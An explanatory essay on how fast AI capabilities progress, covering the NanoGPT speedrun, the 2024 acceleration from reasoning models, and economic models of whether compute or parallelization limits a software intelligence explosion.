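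On average, the large, clear jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. The true share for technology in general is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The results also depend on the curve one expects a trend to follow. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

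Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of ten years. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the image-recognition trend, and chess programs were never more than about four years ahead of theirs. This is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems, because the image-recognition trend before AlexNet consisted of just two contests, and ten years is a very high threshold in a fast-moving field. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, a ten-year jump would have been about a 140,000-fold increase.

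### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of individual improvements in machine learning comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest GPT-2. Contestants use eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. They publish the code for every record-setting run.

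In April 2026 METR analysed the first 77 records, set by 36 contributors. Between May 2024 and March 2026 these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup, or about 4% less time per record. A METR researcher used an AI coding tool to sort the records by how hard the idea was to find. "Shallow" changes included upgrading a software library or adjusting a setting, and "moderate" ones took some expertise to adapt. Together they made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5, or 11% of the total speedup in log terms.

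The table in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and 4 seconds. Together they saved 28 seconds, so even the largest contributed only a seventh of the total.

But METR's categories describe what the contestant had to do, not how hard the original research was. One record that METR classed as shallow cut the time by 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a sophisticated, newly released tool for programming attention efficiently. Ideas that contestants took unchanged from outside the contest account for 55% of the speedup in log terms, and ideas invented in the contest for only 14%. The contest shows that many modest steps can turn existing research into a much faster program, but it is weaker evidence of how that research came about.

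Contestants have introduced more new ideas as they have run out of published ones to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Failed attempts aren't recorded, so the effort behind each gain is hard to judge. METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% reduction in time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. At that price, halving the time again would cost about $170,000, and more if good ideas keep getting harder to find.

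### Records set by AI agents

Four of the 77 records list an AI agent as co-author with a human. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, but most of the recent human records were similar, and four cases are too few for a comparison. One agent, Station, found that the compiled program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Nobody has disclosed how much computing power the agents used, how often they failed, or how closely people directed them.

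In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Prime Intellect describes letting two coding agents work for two weeks on a separate track of the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants on this track can change little except the optimiser and its settings, and they are scored on the number of training steps needed to reach a target loss. The agents made about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports a larger test of 18 models, in which Anthropic's Fable 5 had the best result, at 2,726 steps.

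AI systems have also continued to improve the main record. In June 2026 a system from the developer Recursive cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, or about 3%, according to a post by Yiping Wang on Backlist's *@ypwang61* page. These gains are as small as most human ones, but an agent can try thousands of variations. If small improvements make up most of progress, the ability to run that many trials could matter more than the ability to produce rare insights.

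### What a small contest can't detect

Gundlach used the speedrun to estimate that, with data and model size fixed, algorithms improved about 1.6× a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Progress within the speedrun was much faster, at more than 6× a year, but early entrants were catching up with several years of published research, so Gundlach measured progress from the original GPT-2. Nearly all the gain came from doing fewer arithmetic operations. Other changes, such as using the chips more fully, contributed a factor of only 1.1 during the speedrun, because the starting program was already well optimised.

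He also estimates that better data and better use of it would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year. That figure relies on uncertain details of how OpenAI trained GPT-2 and on scores from a single benchmark.

The 1.6× estimate could be far too low for large models, because the contest accepts only methods that help a small model. Suppose the two methods in the earlier example, whose avoidable loss falls with exponents of 0.04 and 0.05, break even at 1,000 times the contest's compute. At the contest's scale, the method with the better exponent needs (1,000)^0.2, or about 4, times as much compute as the other, so it could not set a record. At a billion times the contest's compute, it needs only about a sixteenth as much as the other. Such a difference in scale is realistic, since 100,000 chips running for a month could do more than 300 million times as much work as eight similar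 chips running for 1.43 minutes.

The contest can also reward tricks that work only at its own scale, such as settings tuned for one size of model. Its founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the winning changes probably won't work on larger models. Gundlach found similar gains for models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though the gains were slightly larger for the small models. This suggests that most of the improvements still work when the model is twelve times larger. But his results don't show which improvements the contest missed, because he tested methods that had already won at small scale.

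Some winning ideas do work in much larger models. Muon, an optimiser that contestants introduced in the third record, was later used to train the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. To find good methods that lose at small scale, someone would have to retest the losing entries at several larger sizes. Few people outside the biggest companies can afford this, so the improvements that matter most at the frontier may also be the easiest to monopolise, at least until rivals work out what changed.

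## Why steady investment can produce sudden gains

Progress can speed up suddenly without a surge of new ideas or spending. The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet the capabilities of the best models have sometimes jumped or begun to rise faster. At least five mechanisms can turn steady inputs into uneven results, and the faster progress that began in 2024 is a good test case for them.

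### A missing part arrives

Some inputs multiply each other, so one weak input limits the value of the rest. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes a language model product as having three such inputs. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness, the software that connects the model to tools, lets it apply that knowledge.

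Suppose a model's chance of finishing a job is the product of three scores, 0.8 for knowledge, 0.1 for access and 0.8 for the harness. It then succeeds 6.4% of the time. Improving knowledge from 0.8 to 0.9 raises this only to 7.2%, but improving access from 0.1 to 0.8 raises it to 51%. A company could spend years on knowledge and the harness and see little improvement, then get the benefit of all that work when it improves access by fixing post-training.

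Reinforcement learning had to wait for a base model that sometimes succeeds. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of being right. Only 1.6% of the problems produce a success to learn from. If the chance per attempt rises to 1%, the share is 15%, and at 10% it is 81%. A team that tried reinforcement learning before base models were good enough would have concluded that it didn't work.

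AlexNet also combined parts that had existed separately for years. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI's loss dropped in 2026 because the gains from two years of research arrived together once the company had solved its problems with scaling pretraining.

### A new use of compute starts small

A company can multiply a tiny expense by ten more easily than its largest one. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. It increases pretraining compute fourfold a year and reinforcement learning compute tenfold every four months. The first tenfold increase adds less than 1% to total compute. After a year, reinforcement learning uses 1,000 units and pretraining 4,000, and about three months later the two are equal.

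The rapid growth then has to stop. Even if the developer gave up pretraining, it could only double the compute for reinforcement learning. After that, that compute could grow no faster than the whole budget.

If test scores rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, they rise by 30 points in the first year, when that compute grows a thousandfold, but by only 6 points a year once it grows fourfold a year. These changes are almost impossible to predict from total compute, which grows fivefold in the first year instead of fourfold.

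### Methods rise and level off

A new method often improves slowly while researchers learn to use it, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of easy gains. The result is an S-shaped curve, and overall progress is the sum of many such curves.

Suppose a new method arrives every four years and eventually adds 10 points, most of them within about two years. Progress averages 2.5 points a year, but if each method's gains follow a typical S-curve, the pace swings between about 0.7 and 5 points a year. If a method that adds 2.5 points arrives every year instead, the pace stays within 1% of 2.5 points a year.

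OpenAI's record looks like two overlapping curves, one for pretraining and one for post-training and reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's loss figures that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, after which pretraining began to improve again. Raschka thinks pretraining never hit a limit but became boring and got less attention.

### A skill passes a threshold

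Many useful tasks need a long series of correct steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error makes the whole task fail, the model completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. It would complete a 20-step task 12% of the time at 90% reliability per step and 82% of the time at 99%.

The table shows what happens if a developer halves the error rate every year.

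| Year | Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 88% | 53% |

Although the underlying progress stays steady throughout, the shorter task goes from nearly impossible to fairly reliable in three or four years, and the longer one follows a few years later.

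The task length at which the model succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, which gives 7 steps at 90% reliability and 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate therefore doubles this length. If tasks that take people longer simply have more steps, this would explain why METR's time horizon grows exponentially. But real models can correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly with length than the formula implies.

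### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about such thresholds since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, quotes their definition of an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply. This worried forecasters, because tests on small models would not show what a larger one could do.

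In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the choice of score. They argued, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that all-or-nothing scores, such as the share of answers that are exactly right, jump suddenly, while the probabilities the same models give to the correct tokens improve smoothly and predictably.

The two sides can be describing the same models. Between years 1 and 2 in the table, scores rise from 80% to 90% on a test that gives credit for each step, and roughly tenfold on a test that counts only finished tasks. The first score is better for forecasting, but a customer who needs the whole task done cares about the second.

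*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested this explanation on 19 models. Their scores on multi-step problems stayed near zero until training compute reached a certain level, then rose suddenly. The researchers next scored each step separately and fitted a trend to the smaller models, leaving out the five best. The trend correctly predicted larger models' performance on every step except the last. In one group of problems, the last step was simple division, which is not an ability unique to large models. The researchers suggest that errors built up over the earlier steps, as in the formula above.

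Changing how a test is scored doesn't remove every jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear only after pretraining loss falls below a certain value, even when the test gives partial credit. They propose defining emergence by loss instead of model size. This would help forecasters, since developers can predict loss well. But a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), cites an experiment in which two models had the same loss but very different abilities when the test material differed from the training data. A loss threshold may therefore hold only for models with similar training.

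### Models arrive in steps

The public sees models only after they are finished. If a laboratory improves its best internal model by one point a month and releases a model every six months, its public score stays flat for six months and then jumps six points in a day.

Long gaps between releases make these jumps look larger. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index more than three times as long as any model since. The next longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting models between September 2024 and June 2026, so recent steps have been fairly small.

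Unevenly timed releases can also distort estimates of the trend. Each record-setting model is one data point, so a period with many releases has more influence on the fitted curve, and frequent releases can be mistaken for fast progress. But releasing a model late only hides progress for a while, so it can't keep the average rate of improvement high for two years.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

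Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a trend break in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual problems

The researchers fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The rest, which fell between these two, were a line with one possible bend, several smoothly accelerating curves, and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and older types of model.

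A flexible curve can always fit old data more closely than a simple one, so the researchers compared how well the curves predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its average error over the following six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. They also tried four ways of preparing the data, including one that filled in the gaps between releases, and the main conclusions stayed the same.

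Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the pair of lines predicted best. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, which then progressed two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the analysis is good evidence that progress sped up but can't determine the exact shape of the new trend.

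WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't emphasised in reinforcement learning. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could have missed a change in the trend.

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. One would expect that difference if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration.

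### Which mechanism fits the break

Release steps are a poor explanation for the faster pace, because it has lasted and still appears after correcting for gaps between releases. A threshold in one test is also unlikely to fully explain it, because the index combines tests of many difficulties, and models would pass their thresholds at different times.

The timing at individual companies suggests that a new method caused the 2024 acceleration at the frontier. nostalgebraist notes that the acceleration was in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic adopted large-scale reasoning training later. Cheaper chips or better public research should have helped both companies at about the same time.

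Dating the break precisely is harder. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated a 90% acceleration in the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in the time horizon to October. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* offers one explanation for an early start, which is that Anthropic may already have used reinforcement learning on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, without teaching it to reason at length. People suspected this because the model was unusually good at programming.

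The early date could also be a product of the fit. Suppose the true trend rises by 6 points a year, jumps in September and then rises by 14 points a year. A continuous line with one bend can't represent the jump, so the fit places the bend earlier, where the two trend lines would meet. A jump of just over 3 points would move the bend five months earlier. The first reasoning model on Epoch AI's list, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points above the previous record, so a jump of that size is plausible.

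Even if reasoning models caused the break, the index can't separate the effects of several changes that came at once. Developers used more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long reasoning before answering, and responding to users began to take far more compute.

### How much reasoning training added

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg tried to express the improvement as an equivalent increase in compute. They first fitted an S-curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's older models to their scores on a benchmark. They then used the curve to estimate how much compute an older type of model would need to match o1's score. They divided this estimate by the compute of GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built from, to get the compute-equivalent gain.

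On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9×. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×. Reasoning training probably increased training compute by less than 20%. Ho and Berg think that, on these benchmarks, the gain may be larger than the Transformer's.

They got similar results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that the later model is the earlier one with reasoning training. Users can switch the later model's long reasoning on or off, which makes it possible to estimate roughly where the gain came from. About half came from the training itself and half from letting the model think for longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with long reasoning off, and another 10 to 20 times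 more with it on.

Relying on longer answers affects how long the gains can last, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer answers with every question. The 10× figure also overstates the saving when a gain depends on answers 20 times as long, since it includes only training compute.

The estimates are rough because outsiders don't know which model o1 or o3 came from, and the data contain few models. The method probably also understates the gain, because some of the progress it attributes to pretraining compute came from better pretraining methods. If compute is less useful than the curve implies, an older type of model would need even more compute to match o1.

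The benefits were broad but uneven. About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed almost no improvement, and most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Reasoning models did far better on competition mathematics but barely better at writing fiction or working out where a photograph was taken. Mathematics answers are easy to check automatically, but that doesn't fully explain the uneven gains, because reasoning models also did well on a test of open-ended creative answers.

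GPT-4o and o3 have similar pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the capability index by Lorica's figures, and 18 points higher in a more recent version from Epoch AI. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart, and the older trend would have produced a gain of fewer than 6 points in that time.

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are a similar pair. Mowshowitz reads their losses as about the same, but GPT-4.5 scores 138 on that version of the index and GPT-5.5 scores 159. These comparisons show how much a model can improve without getting better at predicting text. They don't prove that reinforcement learning caused all of the improvement, because better training data can have the same effect.

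### Was reinforcement learning only catching up?

If reinforcement learning sped up progress because it started with very little compute, the speedup should fade. Josh You made this argument in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* in spring 2025. OpenAI had said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, almost certainly referring to compute for reasoning training, and it released o3 only about four months after o1. Josh You estimated that at that pace, reasoning training would reach the scale of the largest training runs within perhaps a year. Its compute would then grow only as fast as training compute as a whole, about 4× a year.

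Published figures support the claim that reinforcement learning started at a small scale. DeepSeek used an estimated 6 × 10²³ FLOP on it for R1, about 20% of the compute used to pretrain the underlying model. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost at around $1 million, compared with the tens of millions that leading laboratories often spend on pretraining. The share of compute was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But those two models were also trained on reasoning generated by other models, so they show how little compute a developer needs to copy the method, not how much it takes to advance it.

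The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, at least 170 times as much as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. If compute for reinforcement learning grew tenfold every four months and compute for the largest runs grew fourfold a year, the gap would close in about 11 months. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the field was at a "crossover point" where spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were rushing to spend hundreds of millions.

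More compute seemed to help predictably. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports that reinforcement learning showed the same link between compute and performance as pretraining had. The published curves look roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in compute brings a similar gain. If that pattern holds, slowing the growth of reinforcement learning compute from tenfold every four months to fourfold a year would cut the yearly gain from added compute by 80%.

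You also gave reasons why the slowdown might come sooner or not at all. Developers might run short of suitable problems, or find that the skills didn't carry over to work that is hard to check. The many experiments needed to find good problems and reward rules might also cost much more than the final run. On the other hand, progress in reasoning models might have come mainly from better data and algorithms, which could keep improving after compute growth slowed.

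So far, the index shows no slowdown. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months from o1-mini to GPT-5, and by 12.5 points in the 10 months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both gains work out to nearly 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, and that score is close to the trend. By You's estimate, reasoning training should have caught up with the largest runs several months before that.

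This is good evidence against the prediction that overall progress would slow by mid-2026, but weaker evidence against the catch-up argument itself. The faster improvement in OpenAI's pretraining from February 2026 may have replaced the gains from reinforcement learning just as those gains shrank. Companies have published too little about how they divide their compute to show whether this happened.

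Even a temporary acceleration would have had a lasting effect. If the index rose by 14 points a year instead of 6 for two years, models would end up 16 points above the old trend. At the old rate, those 16 points would have taken another two years and eight months.

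## What limits research that speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of about 20 million automated researchers. The growth model predicts that such a workforce would keep accelerating progress if r, the returns to research, is above 1. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, training runs large enough for good ideas to help, and a way to divide the work. Progress could speed up for a while until a shortage of any of these holds it back.

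### When researchers can't replace experiments

Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a change to a model will help, so researchers train models to find out. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that beyond some point, adding more AI systems to write experiments won't speed up research, because there won't be enough chips to run the experiments.

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can only partly replace each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies it to AI research. With equal weights it is

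Y = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each expressed as a multiple of today's level. The parameter ρ sets how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, Y approaches √(K·L), so doubling labour always raises the pace by 41%. If ρ is negative, the amount of each input limits how much the pace can rise by adding more of the other.

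When ρ = −0.2 and compute stays at K = 1, L^(−0.2) falls to 0.063 with a million times the labour and approaches zero as labour grows without limit. That leaves only the ½ from compute, so the pace can't exceed 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's. The table shows how the pace rises with labour for several values of ρ.

| ρ | 10× labour | 1,000× labour | 1,000,000× labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
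| 0 | 3.2× | 32× | 1,000× | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0× | 18× | 109× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 2.8× | 10× | 24× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.9× | 5.6× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |

A well-known estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson reports that estimates across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100 times the present pace.

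A ceiling on the pace of research would still allow a large burst of progress. Suppose research jumps to a ceiling of 32 times today's pace and stays there, while each doubling of software efficiency cuts its growth rate by 29%, as in the earlier example of ideas getting harder to find. If efficiency now doubles every eight months, the next ten doublings would take just under two years, compared with nearly seven years at today's rate. By then, efficiency would be growing at today's rate again.

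### What company spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figure with one for AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how strongly a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

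Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute, and estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. At that value, if labour becomes twice as expensive relative to compute, a company uses six times as much compute per employee. Researchers and compute would then be good substitutes, and compute would not put a ceiling on research progress.

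They then changed one assumption, because a realistic test of a new idea may need more compute as the largest models grow. They counted near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by the compute of the company's training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

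The two versions disagree because the price of an arithmetic operation fell, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. If research depends on the amount of compute, that share went to something that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if compute can substitute for labor. If research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, it went to something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without it.

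The data are too weak to choose between these readings. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute in every year, based on one reported figure for how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier equation, so the close fit (R² = 0.98) is partly automatic. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. That paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings on substitution inconclusive.

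In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion requires only that r be above 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must also become easier to find as software improves. They think this second condition is implausible, because it would allow a fixed number of human researchers to set off an explosion without AI.

The middle case, σ = 1, sets no ceiling but still lowers the returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill guess that AI companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. Labour then gets a weight of one third, and multiplying r by that weight lowers their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63. All their other estimates also drop below 1.

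### Davidson's case for weaker limits

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0, nearer to zero than most estimates for the wider economy. Those estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would multiply research labour by thousands or more. They also tend to measure short-run effects, but over longer periods businesses find new ways to use whatever they have most of. AI systems might reorganise their research within days or weeks.

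The estimates also account for more workers but not for better ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the company's best. Smarter researchers could choose better experiments, stop hopeless ones early, and learn more from small tests. These are guesses by a few people, but they are about AI research, unlike the manufacturing data.

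He also argues that experiments, not compute, are the scarce input. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Doubling both inputs doubles Y for any value of ρ, so the ceiling rises as software improves.

Compute could limit research that speeds itself up if experiments have to grow with the largest models. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the limit, in which only near-frontier experiments count. But experiments also became far larger in absolute terms over those years, so we can't tell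 from the record what would happen if they stopped growing.

Davidson concludes that compute is unlikely to block an explosion early on but could well do so later. He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite this limit, effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. The value of ρ still matters early on, though. With a thousand times today's labour, research moves at 32 times today's pace if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if ρ is −0.2.

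In a METR note (2026) on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, two of the paper's authors list shortages of data and of several kinds of compute among the possible bottlenecks. They do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### When hardware sets the value of an idea

Even with plenty of experiments, fixed hardware would limit the size of the final training run. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains grow with scale. Estimates of r rely on the measured growth of software efficiency, which includes gains that appeared only because companies later used old ideas in training runs with more chips. Those gains would be missing during a software intelligence explosion.

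Forethought's notes on scale-dependent algorithms show how large the correction could be. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that efficiency rose 21,400-fold by 2025 with the actual growth of compute, but would have risen only 155-fold if training runs had been held at 10^18 FLOP. Holding training runs at that size lengthens the doubling time for efficiency from about 7 months to about 13, which would cut an r of 1.89 to about 1.

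In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this lowers r but argues that the correction is small for the figures companies probably use. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another, using better methods, with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, a gain of 3.3×.

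To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 methods on the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain from better methods is 2.5×.

The correction stays small because the company compares successive recipes. Once it has adopted a method, both the old recipe and the new one include it, so later growth in the method's value doesn't affect the comparison. The size of the correction therefore depends on the time between measurements. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew roughly as compute to the power 0.28. If compute grows fivefold a year, such an advantage grows 16% in four months, 57% in a year and about 37-fold in eight years. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months.

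His reply applies to figures inside companies, so it doesn't defend the published estimates of r, many of which compare models years apart. He also relies on rumours of gains of 10× a year and a guess about how companies calculate them. Even his example lowers the yearly growth rate by about a quarter in log terms, which would reduce r from 1.07 to about 0.8. He asks companies to publish the measurements needed to make the correction properly.

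### Finding ideas on a fixed budget

Fixed hardware could also make good ideas harder to find. In an article published by Epoch AI, a researcher at the University of Chicago's XLab reported that his team had reviewed the literature, run some small tests, and concluded that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the article objected that only one of the tested methods was identified as dependent on compute, and that the team had tested it in the wrong way. The method makes a model faster to run by letting several queries share keys and values, but the team measured whether it reduced loss. This objection weakens the evidence from the tests but doesn't apply to the literature review.

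Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode, discusses automated researchers with little compute for experiments. If 20 million of them shared the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, each would have about a twelfth of a chip, and some of the chips would be needed to run the researchers themselves. They could pool their compute for larger experiments, but would then have to agree on which few ideas to test.

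Scale dependence can favour an explosion as well as count against it. Forethought's notes suggest that each increase in the size of training runs makes new improvements available. An explosion that began when companies could train with 10^32 FLOP might yield many methods that don't help at 10^27. More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. According to the notes, if the Transformer were still undiscovered, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale.

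AI systems will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts larger gains where testing takes few resources, such as making a model run efficiently, and smaller gains where it takes many, such as choosing a new architecture. This could cause a "growth spurt" that stops once the slower parts limit overall progress or the faster parts reach a natural maximum, such as full use of the chips.

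### How far research can be divided

Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks the usual models have overlooked another limit. More researchers help only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but if two research teams do the same work, the second copy of the discovery is worth almost nothing.

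The growth model allows for some duplication through the exponent λ, but it sets no maximum on the speed of progress. With λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would speed up progress about 4,000-fold, and enough researchers could achieve any amount of progress in any amount of time, however short. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over.

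AI research has the same problem, because some steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but they can't always make each one finish sooner. If each of 20 improvements builds on the last and takes a week to test, the series takes at least 20 weeks, however many researchers the laboratory employs.

Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and fit their changes together. Trammell calls the tools and methods for this "parallelization technology" and gives Anthropic's teams of cooperating AI agents as an example. At any given time, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology.

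Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual prediction holds, and an explosion follows if r is high enough.
- If it improves faster than the technology frontier but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens, but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

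An r below 1 would still rule out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict one.

Trammell expects a large benefit at first from millions of automated researchers. Copies of one AI system may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. But this raises the limit on how many researchers can work together effectively only once. A workforce that keeps growing could eventually exceed the new limit, and raising it again is itself a research problem.

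Identical copies also have similar blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. His argument about numbers also doesn't rule out AI systems speeding up research by becoming more intelligent. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam (2026) doubts that many agents working in parallel will dramatically increase what AI can do.

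Trammell's argument shows that a forecast based on r alone is incomplete. It doesn't show that the forecast is too high by any particular amount, because nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves. Tadepalli's simulations of an explosion also leave out possible shortages of compute for experiments and training.

### Experiments on the limits

Ho and Whitfill argued in November 2025 that economists had learned most of what they could from the available records, and proposed experiments instead. One would measure how much software progress comes from data, since a large share would make a software explosion less likely. Another would give researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how many improvements each group found. A third set would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

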